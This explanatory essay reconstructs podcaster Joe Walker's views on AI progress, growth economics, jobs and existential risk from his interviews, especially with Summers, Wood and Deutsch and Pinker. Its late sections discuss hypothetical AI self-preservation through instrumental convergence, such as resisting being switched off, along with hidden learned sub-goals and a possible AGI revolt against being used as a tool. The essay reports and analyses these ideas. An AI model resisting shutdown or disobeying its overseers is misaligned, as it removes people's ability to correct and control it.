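# Joe Walker's recurring questions and stated views on AI progress and existential risk

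## Joe Walker's interviews and how to read his views from them

Joe Walker is an Australian interviewer who hosts *The Joe Walker Podcast*, on which he has long conversations with economists, scientists, historians and public officials. The show began in May 2017 as *The Jolly Swagman Podcast*, and his friend Gus co-hosted it early on. For years Walker made it alongside other work, including, by the end, a job at a technology startup. He quit in September 2023 to work only on the podcast, as Walker (2023) explained in *2023 Retrospective*. By then he had a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme the economist Tyler Cowen runs at George Mason University, though he valued the network and the "street cred" more than the money.

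Since 2023, Walker has returned repeatedly to a few questions about artificial intelligence: how fast it will advance, whether it could destroy humanity, whether anyone can forecast such a thing, and how far people and institutions limit what intelligence can do. He had written very little about these questions when DJ Thornton, an economics PhD student and listener, interviewed him for the 2023 episode. Thornton said he had only the podcast and a few old blog posts to prepare from. Readers therefore have to infer Walker's views mostly from his interviews, and interviewers often say things they don't believe.

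Some vocabulary first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Guests define it differently, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts the concept altogether, as Walker (2025) noted in *2025 Retrospective*, a later interview in which the macroeconomist Zac Gross questioned him. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AGI need not be transformative, at least not quickly: a system could match people at intellectual work and still take decades to spread through hospitals, building sites and government departments. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. (A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would fall outside that definition.)

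### How he prepares

In October 2024 Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who studies tools for learning and thinking, visited Walker in San Francisco and filmed him preparing to interview the economist Larry Summers. In *Behind the Scenes of My Interview Research Process*, Walker says he studies for 8 to 14 hours a day for one to three weeks before a recording.

He took even longer to prepare for Nassim Taleb, the trader and writer on risk, spending close to 200 hours before a conversation of about two hours. He spent about 50 hours on a course that Taleb teaches and another 40 or so working through probability and statistics textbooks with a tutor. He then read full-time for about nine days, which Matuschak estimated at a further hundred hours.

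Walker reads with the paper book on his desk and a digital copy loaded into an AI chatbot, which he questions when he doesn't understand a passage. At the end of each chapter he turns the important points into flashcards, and he tests himself on them the next morning. His deck for the interview with the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had four or five hundred cards. He puts possible questions on a digital board with a column for each topic (Matuschak read out one headed "Precautionary Principle & AI") and does most of the sorting in the last day or two before the interview. Some of his reading is meant to rule out his own favourite questions before a guest does. He may also show the draft list to other people and ask what is missing.

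Because of two habits from that session, the slant of Walker's questions may reflect sound interviewing technique as much as conviction. He kept a highlighted note to practise putting more context into the preface of a question, because a fuller preface gets a better answer. One of his flashcards on interviewing is a reminder to "flip the sign", that is, to ask what someone would not do instead of what they would.

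Walker told Gross that he emails guests the topics but generally not the questions, partly because he is still writing the questions the night before and partly because he does not want rehearsed answers. So when a guest who has thought little about AI says something striking about it, it is often a first reaction.

### The episodes on AI

The episode list of Walker's *The Joe Walker Podcast* gives dates and guests from May 2021 to the end of 2025, and the show's feed continues it through 2026. These are the episodes in which AI is a main subject or a definite part of the argument. "P(doom)", in the title of the Deutsch and Pinker episode, is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run AI models.

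| Published | Guest | Profession | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Richard Rhodes | Historian | The making of the atomic bomb, with a parallel to AGI |
| December 2023 | David Deutsch and Steven Pinker | Physicist; psychologist | AGI, p(doom) and progress |
| October 2024 | Larry Summers | Economist, former US Treasury Secretary | AGI as the next industrial revolution |
| May 2025 | Ken Henry | Economist, former head of the Australian Treasury | AGI and the public service, within a talk on economic reform |
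| July 2025 | Francis Fukuyama | Political scientist | AGI, human nature and liberal democracy |
| June 2026 | Danielle Wood | Economist, chair of Australia's Productivity Commission | Profits, jobs, diffusion and regulation |
| August 2026 | Andrew Charlton | Economist and government minister | Compute series: national AI strategy |
| August 2026 | Janet Egan | National security researcher | Compute series: the strategic case |
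| October 2026 | Tim Nelson | Energy economist | Compute series: electricity |
| November 2026 | John Hempton | Fund manager and short seller | Compute series: AI as a business |

AI also came up briefly in other interviews. Thornton counted six episodes in 2023 that touched on it. In one, Walker asked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman whether AI systems would reduce bias, and in another he asked the philosopher Peter Singer whether a utilitarian should wish a victorious AI well after human extinction. Walker wanted the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram on the show mainly to discuss AI, but he ran out of time after more than four hours.

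Economists are the largest group among his guests. Of the 46 episodes with a guest that the show released between May 2021 and December 2025, 14 feature at least one economist. Many of the other guests are historians, political scientists, philosophers, former senior officials and natural scientists, such as the biochemist Katalin Karikó. From May 2021 to November 2026, no guest was an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) or a scientist from an AI laboratory. Summers had the closest tie to a laboratory, since he was on OpenAI's board when Walker interviewed him, but he served there as an economist and former official. Egan works full time on AI's consequences for national security.

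Walker's guests do not include the people best placed to set out the technical case that AI could cause a catastrophe, so that case comes up only if Walker or a guest from another field raises it.

Walker said in 2023 that he chooses guests first by whom he is reading and wants to learn from, a criterion he called selfish. After that, the choice depends on who says yes (about half of those he emails cold) and on some balance between topics. Chad Jones, a Stanford economist known for his work on growth, declined.

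By the end of 2025 he had a more general rule, which he called "counterfactual value", of doing interviews that would add something nobody else was adding. By that rule, AI was worth drawing attention to in early 2023, when he thought newspapers were neglecting it, and much less so by December 2025, when many other podcasts were covering it. Walker gave Gross two more reasons for holding back. He had grown sceptical that large language models would lead to AGI, and he was daunted by the technical preparation, since he did not want to interview the leader of an AI laboratory without perhaps three or four weeks of study. This partly explains the absence of laboratory leaders from his interviews. Neither Gross nor Walker brought up alignment researchers. Eight months later Walker began a series on compute. In *Compute in Australia*, he presented it as an inquiry into whether and how the country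 should build a large compute industry of its own. The first guest, in *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI* (2026), was a minister who helps to shape the government's AI strategy.

The Fukuyama episode follows the same rule. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker says that he looked for important topics on which Fukuyama had said little, and that AI was the obvious one. This approach is better for getting fresh material than considered answers, and Fukuyama several times declined to predict anything. Walker told Gross afterwards that he was struck that a thinker at Stanford, surrounded by a technological revolution, had not thought much about its implications for his own work.

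### Sponsors

Some of the show's sponsors have a stake in these subjects. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, sponsored the Fukuyama episode. Risks from advanced AI are among the problems it wants people to work on. Effective Altruism Australia, which raises money for highly rated charities, sponsored the Danielle Wood interview. Many people in the effective altruism movement consider AI a leading existential risk, though the organisation's advertisement on the show was about donating to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The economic research institute e61 also sponsored the Wood interview, and then the compute series.

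Sponsorship does not show what Walker believes, because a sponsor pays to reach listeners and the host can disagree with it entirely. Walker also told Gross that he was "pathologically independent" and disliked even the thought of an institution editing his opinions, though most hosts would say the same. At most, sponsorship may suggest some affinity, since he said in 2023 that asking listeners for money might be better than advertising a sponsor he had no close connection to.

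Walker's tie to e61 goes beyond advertising. In *weekend reading selected links 134*, he mentions an essay on Australia's data centre opportunity that he wrote with two people from e61. Because he co-wrote it, its arguments are fair evidence of his views on data centres, regardless of what e61 has paid him.

### What counts as evidence of his view

The best evidence is what Walker says directly when someone else is asking the questions, as in his sessions with Thornton, Matuschak and Gross. Thornton asked him whether humans are really just Turing machines (roughly, whether a computer could in principle do whatever a mind does). Walker said his default answer was yes, but he was open to the possibility that biology contributes something special. These statements still need some care, because Walker chose the two listeners himself, the exchanges about AI are short, and he told Gross to take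 his doubts about language models as those of a "complete rank amateur".

Walker also asserts premises, claims he states as true on the way to a question. These deserve real weight as evidence of his views, because he volunteers them in front of someone who may know better, and he told Matuschak how much he fears losing a guest's respect with a silly question. But he also uses premises to give the audience context and steer the guest. He trains himself to put a lot into his prefaces, and he may well state a premise there with a bit more confidence than he would show if someone asked him about it directly.

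Walker's objections are weaker evidence of his views, because sometimes he believes them and sometimes he is only testing the guest. When Fukuyama argued that longer lives would be a social disaster, Walker pushed back, and this was his own view, since he later told Gross that people are "way too accepting of death". In the same conversation with Gross, though, he argued for a position he didn't hold, that Australia should build more big cities. He invited Gross to attack it, then admitted "I'm on your side"; he had wanted to stress-test the idea.

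(Silence tells us even less. Walker meant to put an objection about AI's goals to Pinker in December 2023 and never did, and for the first part of that recording his software kept freezing, so that he could not follow the argument, let alone interrupt it.)

Walker's hypotheticals are the weakest evidence of his views, because he can ask a guest to assume something and reason from it without thinking it likely or even possible.

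In the Fukuyama interview, Walker said it was now "strikingly plausible" that we could have AGI by the end of the decade. He asserted this premise himself rather than crediting it to someone else or asking Fukuyama to grant it for the sake of argument, so it is fair to hold him to it. But it commits him to little, since someone who gave AGI by 2030 a one-in-ten chance could say the same.

Later Walker asked Fukuyama what political order would best suit a society of "non-thymotic, Spock-like AIs". *Thymos* is the Greek word Fukuyama uses for the part of the soul that craves recognition and gives rise to pride and anger, so these AIs would have neither. When Fukuyama started talking about technology billionaires, Walker reminded him that they were taking the AIs' nature as an assumption, and Fukuyama said flatly that the scenario was never going to happen. Walker did not argue, and instead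 offered "something more realistic", a future in which language models keep improving, begin to act on their own and convince millions of people that they are conscious. He had never claimed that the first scenario would happen, so he had no reason to defend it. He had also suggested "market-oriented authoritarianism" as an answer to his question, but it would be a misreading to quote that as the political order he favors for AIs.

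Some of his questions fall in between. In the same interview, he said that "a lot of reasonable people" predict machines that can fully replace human labour by the end of the century, and then asked Fukuyama to assume this would happen. Calling these people reasonable only faintly endorses their prediction, so it is safer to read the question as a hypothetical.

The ranking also helps when his remarks seem to conflict. In December 2025 he told Gross that he would be "very surprised" if AGI arrived by the end of the decade. He may have changed his mind since talking to Fukuyama, or he may always have thought it plausible but unlikely. Either way, his answer to Gross counts for more because Gross had asked him what he thought.

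## How fast AI will advance and what it will do to economic growth

### Walker's dates and odds

Walker has asked many questions about when AGI will arrive but has said less about his own view. In the 2023 retrospective, he called AI a "blind spot" in that year's episodes and said he had held back partly on purpose, as a hedge against the hype. He gave no date or odds. In 2025 he discussed the end of the decade as a possible date, first in his "strikingly plausible" remark to Fukuyama and then, with more doubt, in his answer to Gross.

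Gross asked Walker whether he doubted that AGI would come soon or doubted that it would change much. "A little bit of both," Walker said. Even with AGI, he did not expect "a shift to utopia overnight", partly because of the Baumol effect, in which slow-improving activities take a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. He still called AI "a massive deal as a technological revolution".

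The following June, in *What Transformative AI Could Mean for Australia*, Walker told Danielle Wood that he put the chance of AI mattering at least as much as the internet at 90 to 95%, and, more tentatively, the chance of it mattering at least as much as the Industrial Revolution at 20 to 40%. He said he is always "semi-ironic" when he uses subjective probabilities like these. By the Industrial Revolution comparison he meant a new growth regime, a long period in which the economy grows at a different characteristic rate. He was referring to growth in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The Industrial Revolution raised that growth from nearly zero to about 1% a year or a little more, and he imagined AI multiplying it by three to five. Starting from 1%, that would cut the time productivity takes to double from about 70 years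 to between 14 and 23.

Walker went further in August 2026, when he told Andrew Charlton that he had lived his whole life without a truly major technological revolution until that year. He did not count the internet, because its effect on productivity growth was small compared with that of the two industrial revolutions. His claim about 2026 is hard to reconcile with odds of 20 to 40%, unless "truly major" includes something between the internet and the Industrial Revolution, such as electrification, or he was speaking loosely.

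Walker's views probably did change on some points. He sounded more doubtful about AGI by 2030 at the end of 2025 than in the middle of that year, and in 2026 he sounded more impressed by how large AI's effects are likely to be. His 2026 remarks don't retract the doubt about 2030, because neither the odds nor the talk of a revolution included a date for AGI. AI could raise the growth rate in the 2040s, or without ever matching people across the full range of intellectual work.

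### Summers on bottlenecks and the automation of research

The reasoning behind those odds is easiest to follow in Walker's October 2024 interview with Larry Summers, *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution* (Walker, 2024). Walker approached growth in steps and first got Summers to take a position on the inputs, asking which bottleneck to scaling AI (data, chips, capital, energy and so on) he thought people most underrated.

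Summers first named the need for new ideas, which was not on the list. He meant better ways to strengthen reasoning, use compute efficiently and generate training data. Among the physical limits, he expected chips to constrain progress first and energy later. His answer has held up fairly well. Janet Egan told Walker (2026), in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, that the world was short of compute even though the total stock was more than tripling each year. She also said that better algorithms keep making any given level of ability cheaper to achieve, while the most capable new models need ever more compute. On her account, progress depends on both ideas and chips, and limits on them have not yet stopped it.

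Walker then asked Summers roughly what share of their time AI researchers spent on tasks that AI would be doing in five years. Summers said he would be quite surprised by less than 25% or more than 75%. Walker tried to settle on "about 50%", but Summers declined because he wanted to keep "the sense of very great uncertainty". He added that the share depends on what counts as research, since researchers spend part of the day scheduling meetings and ordering lunch, and AI will take over those chores early.

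Walker told Charlton that by August 2026, less than two years into the five years, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing 80% of the code that the company merged into its software. Charlton replied that someone at a major laboratory had told him much the same about their own job, which was now less about writing code and more about "research taste", the judgement of what is worth trying.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers spent 40% of their time in 2024 writing code and AI now does 80% of that work. AI would then have taken over 32% of their 2024 working time, already above the lower bound of Summers's 25% to 75% range. If they spent only 20% of their time on code, the figure would be 16%. Both figures somewhat overstate AI's share, because people still have to specify the code and check it. Even so, with three years left, a final share under 25% looks unlikely, and the upper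 bound of 75% looks more doubtful than the lower bound.

Walker warned Charlton against reading too much into the 80%. He said that automating coding is not the same as automating AI research, because extra code brings diminishing returns and someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

### Growth ten times faster, or growth that keeps accelerating

Before asking about faster growth, Walker asked why growth had been so steady. He said that American output per person had grown about 2% a year for 150 years, and that this trend had resumed even after the Great Depression cut output by about a fifth in four years. Summers thought this overstated the stability. Productivity grew much faster from 1945 to 1973 than it did later, and apart from a good decade from the mid-1990s, its growth had been well below 1% a year. Labour force growth had also changed, as women entered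 paid work (which can happen only once) and birth rates fell. If the 2% is partly a coincidence of trends that moved in different directions, it is weaker evidence that some underlying law will hold growth down when AI arrives, though it isn't evidence that growth will take off either.

Walker next asked Summers how likely it was that AI would start a regime with growth ten times faster than today's, given that the growth rate of the world economy has itself risen over many thousands of years. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in about 3.8 years, compared with about 35 years at 2%. Summers found growth that fast hard to imagine, because it takes a certain time to put up a building or even to make a plan. But he thought a substantial acceleration was possible, and he noted that people before the Industrial Revolution probably could not have imagined the growth that followed it.

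The next and most radical version was an "economic singularity", in which the growth rate rises every year. Walker described the mechanism as "we automate A in our production function". A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes from its labour and capital, and A stands for its technology. Research raises A, but at present it needs people, whose number grows slowly. If AI did the research, better technology would increase output, which would pay for more chips to do more research and raise A again. A narrower loop within this one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI researches AI and each model helps to build a better one. Summers had raised this idea near the start, when he said that "fire doesn't make more fire" but that AI could improve itself.

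The loop does not guarantee acceleration, as a toy model shows. Let R be the amount of research being done, and let the growth rate of A be R divided by A^b, where b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If people do the research and their number grows at a rate n, the growth rate of A settles at n/b. If AI does all the research and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1−b). Growth then accelerates if b is below 1, stays constant if b equals 1, and slows down if b is above 1. (Reinvesting the extra output in more chips would make acceleration easier.) So growth could slow down even with fully automated research if new ideas get harder to find fast enough. Walker touched on this with Charlton when he spoke of the declining returns to code.

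### The Baumol reply

Summers relied on a different argument, the Baumol effect, which Walker had suggested when asking him for the best economic case against ever-rising growth. As Summers explained it, when an activity becomes much more productive, its products get much cheaper. Unless people buy a great deal more of them, the activity's share of total spending shrinks. Overall productivity growth is an average across sectors, weighted by size, so the sectors whose productivity grows fastest count for less and less. Farming's share shrank this way because people want only so much food, and manufacturing's is now shrinking too.

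Summers's best example was lighting, which he borrowed from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. The productivity of lighting rose by roughly 8 to 10% a year for many decades. People used more of it, for example to let children play baseball at night. But candlemaking was a significant industry in the nineteenth century, and nobody today thinks of lighting as an important part of the economy. Summers expected AI to leave behind activities that need time and other people. He said, for example, that twenty minutes of intimacy between two people will always take twenty minutes. He expected such activities to take up a growing share of spending.

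Suppose, for illustration, that AI improves half the economy by 20% a year while the other half improves by 1%. Overall growth is 10.5%. If the fast-improving sector then shrinks to a tenth of spending, overall growth drops to 2.9%, even though that sector is still improving by 20% a year.

The fast sector's share of spending takes time to shrink, however. In the extreme case, where people consume the two kinds of goods in fixed proportions however cheap one gets, the same growth rates would take the fast sector from half of spending to a tenth in about 13 years, and total output would double over that time. If people bought somewhat more of the cheap goods, the boom would last longer. The Baumol effect is therefore a good argument against growth that accelerates forever, but a much weaker one against a decade or two of very fast growth.

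The reply would fail altogether if demand for what AI makes were so elastic that its share of spending never fell. It would also fail if the slow sector sped up because AI and robots learned to build houses and look after the sick. Unlike lighting, AI could do research that speeds up every other sector. If the slow nine-tenths in the example improved by 5% a year instead of 1%, overall growth would be 6.5%. Even then, some of the sector would stay slow if people prefer to have a human do certain things for them.

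Summers also answered a slightly different question from the one Walker asked. Walker had wondered about bottlenecks inside research, such as an experiment that takes two years however clever the scientist is. A bottleneck there would stop the feedback loop itself. Summers talked instead about shares of consumer spending, which limit the loop's effect on the overall economy but don't stop the loop. Walker said "Right" and moved on to developing countries without returning to research bottlenecks, which would have been the most important follow-up in the interview. An AI sector can improve very quickly within a slow-growing economy, so Summers's argument is no reassurance about the runaway AI that Deutsch and Pinker had debated on the show the year before.

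### Acemoglu's low estimate

At the end of the interview, Walker said that most academic economists did not seem convinced that AI had extraordinary economic potential. He cited Daron Acemoglu, who had won the Nobel Prize that week and who predicted that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.6% over ten years (about 0.06% a year). Walker asked Summers what the economics profession was missing, which assumes that it had overlooked something.

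Summers said he had "huge respect" for Acemoglu but found the analysis unconvincing because it left out the possibility that AI would speed up science and social science or lead to better decisions. He compared it to IBM's old conclusion that the world would need five mainframe computers, and to AT&T's past failure to imagine demand for a million mobile phones.

The comparisons prove little, since many technologies have also fallen short of forecasts. The objection about science is much stronger. An estimate that counts only the existing tasks AI can do more cheaply is almost bound to be too low, because it leaves out the feedback loop. But pointing out that omission doesn't show how large the effect is, and Summers offered no estimate of his own. His view lies well above 0.6% in a decade and well below a doubling every four years, which leaves a very wide range.

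### The internet or the Industrial Revolution?

In 2026, Walker asked Wood, whose Productivity Commission advises the Australian government on economic policy, what she thought of his odds. She said that the internet and the Industrial Revolution were the right way to think about the range of plausible outcomes, but she would not put probabilities on them.

For the lower end, Wood cited the Commission's estimate that AI could raise labour productivity (output per hour worked) by about 4% over a decade. The Commission based this on how much time AI saves on particular tasks and how many tasks across the economy it might affect. The gain works out to about 0.4% a year, which is about what Australia had averaged over the previous ten years, so it would roughly double the growth rate. Wood called the estimate conservative and "very achievable". It is between six and seven times the number Walker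 gave for Acemoglu, but Walker did not say which measure of productivity that number used, so the two may not be directly comparable.

The Commission did not model a more optimistic case. Wood thought there was "a real chance" of growth on the scale Walker had in mind, but only if AI changed the process of innovation. Walker said the optimists and super-optimists disagree mainly about "whether AI can automate R&D itself", and Wood agreed. Summers had accused Acemoglu of leaving out this source of growth, and the Commission's 4% figure also excludes it.

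Two years after the Summers interview, the effect on productivity was still hard to see. In surveys, about 60% of Australian businesses said they used AI in some form, but Wood thought much of this use was superficial, such as writing emails to clients. The largest productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies took decades, and sometimes more than a century, to appear because firms had to reorganise around the new machines. Wood expected the gains from AI to come faster, but still to take "years to decades". Walker had wondered whether AI might be the first technology to spread itself, since it can teach people how to use it. He had used Claude to learn Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He then noticed that this only works for people who already use AI.

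AI's effect on spending was easy to see. In August 2026 Walker put that year's worldwide investment in data centres at about a trillion US dollars, and Charlton said that AI accounted for more than all of the recent growth in American output. This growth is different from the productivity boom that Walker and Summers had discussed, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. The spending shows that investors are betting on the boom, but later productivity figures will be needed to tell whether they are right.

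### Jobs

Walker's view of jobs is more settled than his view of growth. Some of his technologist friends expected a sudden "jobpocalypse", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was saying on television that AI would eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Walker told Wood he increasingly thought the economics would be "much more subtle than that". In August he told Egan he was "personally sceptical" of such scenarios, though he considered them a tail risk worth thinking about.

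Wood largely agreed and explained why. The simplest way to estimate AI's effect is to break each job into tasks and ask which ones AI can do. Using this method, Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, found that about 4% of Australian jobs, including data entry, were at high risk of automation. In another 31%, it found that AI was likely to take over some, but not all, tasks.

But counting tasks leaves out how they depend on one another. AI can read medical scans at least as well as a radiologist, yet the number of radiologists in the United States has gone up. Someone has to talk to the patients and take responsibility when a reading is wrong, and that work is hard to separate from reading the scans. If AI makes a service cheaper and customers respond by buying much more of it, employers may also need more people for the part that AI cannot do. Summers's argument depended on demand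 too, but here elastic demand protects workers.

Wood's most speculative point is that the Baumol effect could be good news, because the slow-growing human sector that lowers the growth rate would also be where the jobs are. The economist Alex Imas has suggested that when AI can supply endless books and music for almost nothing, people will put a higher value on things made or done by other people, from care to artisan bread. Part of the appeal is scarcity, since not everyone can have the same personal trainer, so this demand is hard to satisfy. Walker liked the idea, but it depends on a guess about what people will want in a world nobody has lived in.

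Wood worried more about beginners than about unskilled workers. Judgement and accountability are the hardest things to hand over to AI, and people have usually learned them by doing the dull work that AI now does. Walker cited a surprising finding from Greg Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* that unskilled workers gained the most relative to others during the Industrial Revolution, partly because machines could not match their dexterity or social intelligence. He suspected AI might turn out differently.

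He also raised a problem for his own side's argument. As AI takes over the tasks in a job one by one, the worker becomes more productive and wages rise. But once only one task is left, the employer has a strong incentive to automate that too, and the job disappears. Wood accepted that this could happen in some jobs, perhaps truck driving, but not in all of them, because many involve judgement that people will want someone to be accountable for.

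Egan put a similar point to Walker about horses, whose numbers grew through the early Industrial Revolution and collapsed once engines were cheap enough. Walker answered with the economist Brian Albrecht's article *You Are Not a Horse*, and Egan granted that people, unlike horses, find other work. Neither mentioned what Walker had said to Wood two months earlier. If wages and employment hold up until the last task is automated, the stable job figures that Egan acknowledged can't settle whether Walker is right to be sceptical, because we would expect them early on even if he is wrong.

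## Whether the arguments for AI catastrophe hold, and whether it can be given a probability

The economists' arguments about growth don't settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Walker took up that question most directly in December 2023, when he brought together the Oxford physicist David Deutsch and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Both are prominent defenders of the idea of progress and think fears of AI doom are exaggerated. But in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, they give different reasons for that view, some of which contradict each other.

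### Slow experiments and runaway AI

Pinker's case against a runaway AI rests on the need for experiments. Nobody can work out whether a drug is effective just by thinking. Someone has to give it to patients and wait. If an AI needs new knowledge to become powerful, and can get it only from experiments, it can't progress much faster than the experiments do. Deutsch made the same point about hardware, arguing that an AI would have to do science to get better chips. He called the runaway part of the doom scenario one of the least plausible.

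This argument works well against an AI that becomes all-powerful within hours, but less well against one that improves quickly over a few years, because experiments in AI research are mostly runs on computers. Many take hours or weeks, and better algorithms can make a system more capable on existing chips. A dangerous system might not need much new knowledge either, since people already know a fair amount about making viruses and breaking into computers. A catastrophe could also unfold over ten years. Slow experiments would give people more time to notice trouble, but this would help only if they used that time to respond.

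Pinker also wondered why anyone would want AGI, given that specialised machines are much more efficient. Deutsch replied that his washing machine contains a universal computer. Manufacturers once built custom circuits for washing machines, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that it was easier to use one and program it. He suspected that people would want AGI for similar reasons, though he saw no sign of it arriving soon.

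### Whether a powerful AI would obey

Their main disagreement was about obedience. Pinker, following David Hume, held that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence. A thermostat has a goal and almost no intelligence, and a brilliant machine could have whatever goal its designers gave it. It could look for new cures without wanting to get up and walk around. So he saw no reason why a powerful AI would mind being a slave, and he preferred that AIs be built as tools.

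Deutsch thinks this is impossible for an AGI, and his argument has several steps:

1. Nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, nobody would have guessed that uranium would help to supply the world's electricity, and a machine incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.
2. A creative mind must therefore be free to explore any idea, and it has to choose between paths, such as steam, batteries or solar energy.
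3. To choose well it needs values, and it must be able to change them, or it will eventually get stuck.
4. A mind that can change its values can't be relied on to obey.

Deutsch adds that AGIs would be people. A universal computer can carry out any computation that a physical object can, and the brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do everything a mind does. Forcing such a program to work for us would be slavery, and the most plausible doom scenario he can see is a slave revolt. He would raise AGIs as members of society, with rights and an education, because that is the only known way to keep a creative mind from becoming immoral. He thinks we are very good at this with children, of whom perhaps one in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society.

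Pinker accepted that a creative machine might need unlimited access to knowledge, but asked why it would need unlimited freedom over its goals. This seems to be the weak point in Deutsch's argument. An engineer can abandon steam for solar power without ever giving up the aim of generating electricity. Deutsch needs to show that changing one's methods leads to changing one's ultimate aims, and he mostly asserts it. (They also argued at length about whether a silicon mind would feel anything. That matters for whether the arrangement would be slavery, but a machine could revolt without feeling anything at all.)

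The figure for children doesn't carry over to AGIs very well, either. Children are separate people, whereas a company could copy one AGI a million times, along with any flaw in its values.

But Pinker's position has a gap too, which Walker had noticed. He told Thornton a couple of weeks later that he had wanted to raise instrumental convergence with Pinker, an idea he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A terminal goal is what an agent ultimately wants, and an instrumental goal is something that helps it get there. Agents with completely different terminal goals may converge on the same instrumental ones, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and developing technology. Even without a human love of freedom, an AI whose only aim is to cure a disease has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't cure anything once it is off. Walker added that training might give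 a model sub-goals that its developers can't see.

The separation of goals from intelligence helps the pessimists at least as much as it helps Pinker. If intelligence doesn't bring particular goals with it, a good outcome depends on whether designers can give a system the goals they intend. Instrumental convergence shows only that self-preservation would often be useful. A system with a small task and little power might gain nothing by resisting its operators.

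The disagreement has high practical stakes because the two remedies are opposites. Deutsch recommends giving AGIs freedom and thinks that keeping them as tools would cause the revolt. If Pinker is right, giving them that freedom would be needlessly dangerous.

### Safety as ordinary engineering

Walker then gave them an estimate by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that the world had roughly 300 AI or machine learning researchers for every researcher working on AGI safety. He asked whether that ratio was about right or should go up or down.

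Neither answered in those terms. Pinker said that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher. Nobody hires one team to design a bicycle tyre that holds air and another to stop it blowing out, because not blowing out is part of what a tyre is for. Some safety features, such as airbags, are add-ons, but he thought most safety belongs in the basic design. Deutsch agreed about today's AI. For example, the public argues over how much safer than human drivers driverless cars must be, and then engineers meet that standard. But he compared an AGI safety researcher to a starship safety researcher, who can't do much because nobody knows how starships will work.

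Walker had asked how the field actually worked, but Pinker's answer describes how it ought to work. A ratio of 300 to 1 would be harmless if the 300 were building safety in as they went, but they would have to know how. The tyre comparison is misleading here because engineers understand why tyres burst and can test them until they do. Developers train an AI model instead of designing its behaviour piece by piece, and they can't yet fully check what goals it has learned.

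The starship comparison doesn't fit well with what Deutsch argued earlier in the dialogue. Although he saw no sign of AGI, he had already offered advice on making it safe, proposing that AGIs be given rights and an education so that they wouldn't become enemies of civilisation.

### The worst actor and the race

Walker's best objection in the dialogue was to a different argument of Pinker's. Pinker had said elsewhere that people smart enough to build a superintelligence wouldn't be stupid enough to release one with the wrong goals, and that they could always turn it off. Walker replied that the most malicious or least competent developer matters more than the typical one. He added that a race makes this worse, because whoever cuts corners on safety gets to AGI sooner.

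Suppose twenty organisations can build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 1% chance of releasing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Pinker answered that more sophisticated systems take more people to build, and large groups of people work under the ordinary constraints of companies and institutions. He said a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and governments combined. This counts in his favour, because if only five organisations can build the dangerous system, the 18% falls to about 5%.

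But he didn't answer the part about the race. The organisations racing are large, and if competition raises each one's chance of a disastrous release from 1% to 3%, the total for five of them is back up to 14%. His reply also applies better to building a system than to using one. Once a large company has trained a model, thieves may copy it, or the company may publish it for anyone to download. Later in the same conversation, Deutsch pointed out that making nuclear weapons takes a much smaller share of a country's wealth now than it did in 1944. If AI follows that pattern, the need for a large organisation will protect us only for a while.

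Pinker conceded that we don't know whether defenders will outsmart someone who uses AI to engineer a supervirus. But he thought it preposterous that an AI would cure cancer by exterminating humanity, or turn everyone into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. He thought people would discover the real hazards as they built particular systems and saw what harm those systems did. Most engineering has improved this way, but the approach works only if people survive the first serious failure.

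Walker had a related worry about Deutsch's optimism. He told Thornton it reminded him of the saying that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. It relies on the friends of progress staying ahead of its enemies, and Walker wanted to object that "attack beats defence". His extreme example was a civilisation that could create black holes and launch them at others, who could not build a wall to stop them. With weapons like that, a single bad or incompetent person would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The claim that attack beats defence is a reasonable warning about some technologies, but it is too strong as a general law, since vaccines and software updates often favour the defender. When Thornton asked what it implied for AGI policy, Walker said he didn't have "very formed thoughts on this yet".

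### Deutsch and Pinker on p(doom)

Walker asked both men whether it was legitimate to talk about p(doom). Pinker thought it reasonable to put a number on one's confidence in a claim, unless people know so little that they are in effect picking numbers at random.

Deutsch objected to giving AI catastrophe any probability. He said that someone who gives a p(doom) of exactly 0 or 1 is saying that no evidence could change their mind, which breaks the rules of probabilistic reasoning. But he thought anyone who gives a number in between has already lost the argument. Even if they say one in a million, the other person will reply that this is far too high for the end of the human race, that the loss would be infinite, and that they must therefore do whatever it takes to prevent it. He added that they would be arguing about what is in somebody's head, which has nothing to do with what will happen.

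The trouble comes from the word "infinite". One in a million times 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths. That is a serious risk. If we value a life at $10 million, for illustration, it would be worth spending up to $80 billion to remove the risk entirely. It would not be worth shutting down the world economy. So a person can give a small p(doom) and still refuse to pay an unlimited price. (Infinite losses also make choices impossible, since giving up AI might itself slightly raise the chance of extinction from something else, and then both options have an infinite expected cost.)

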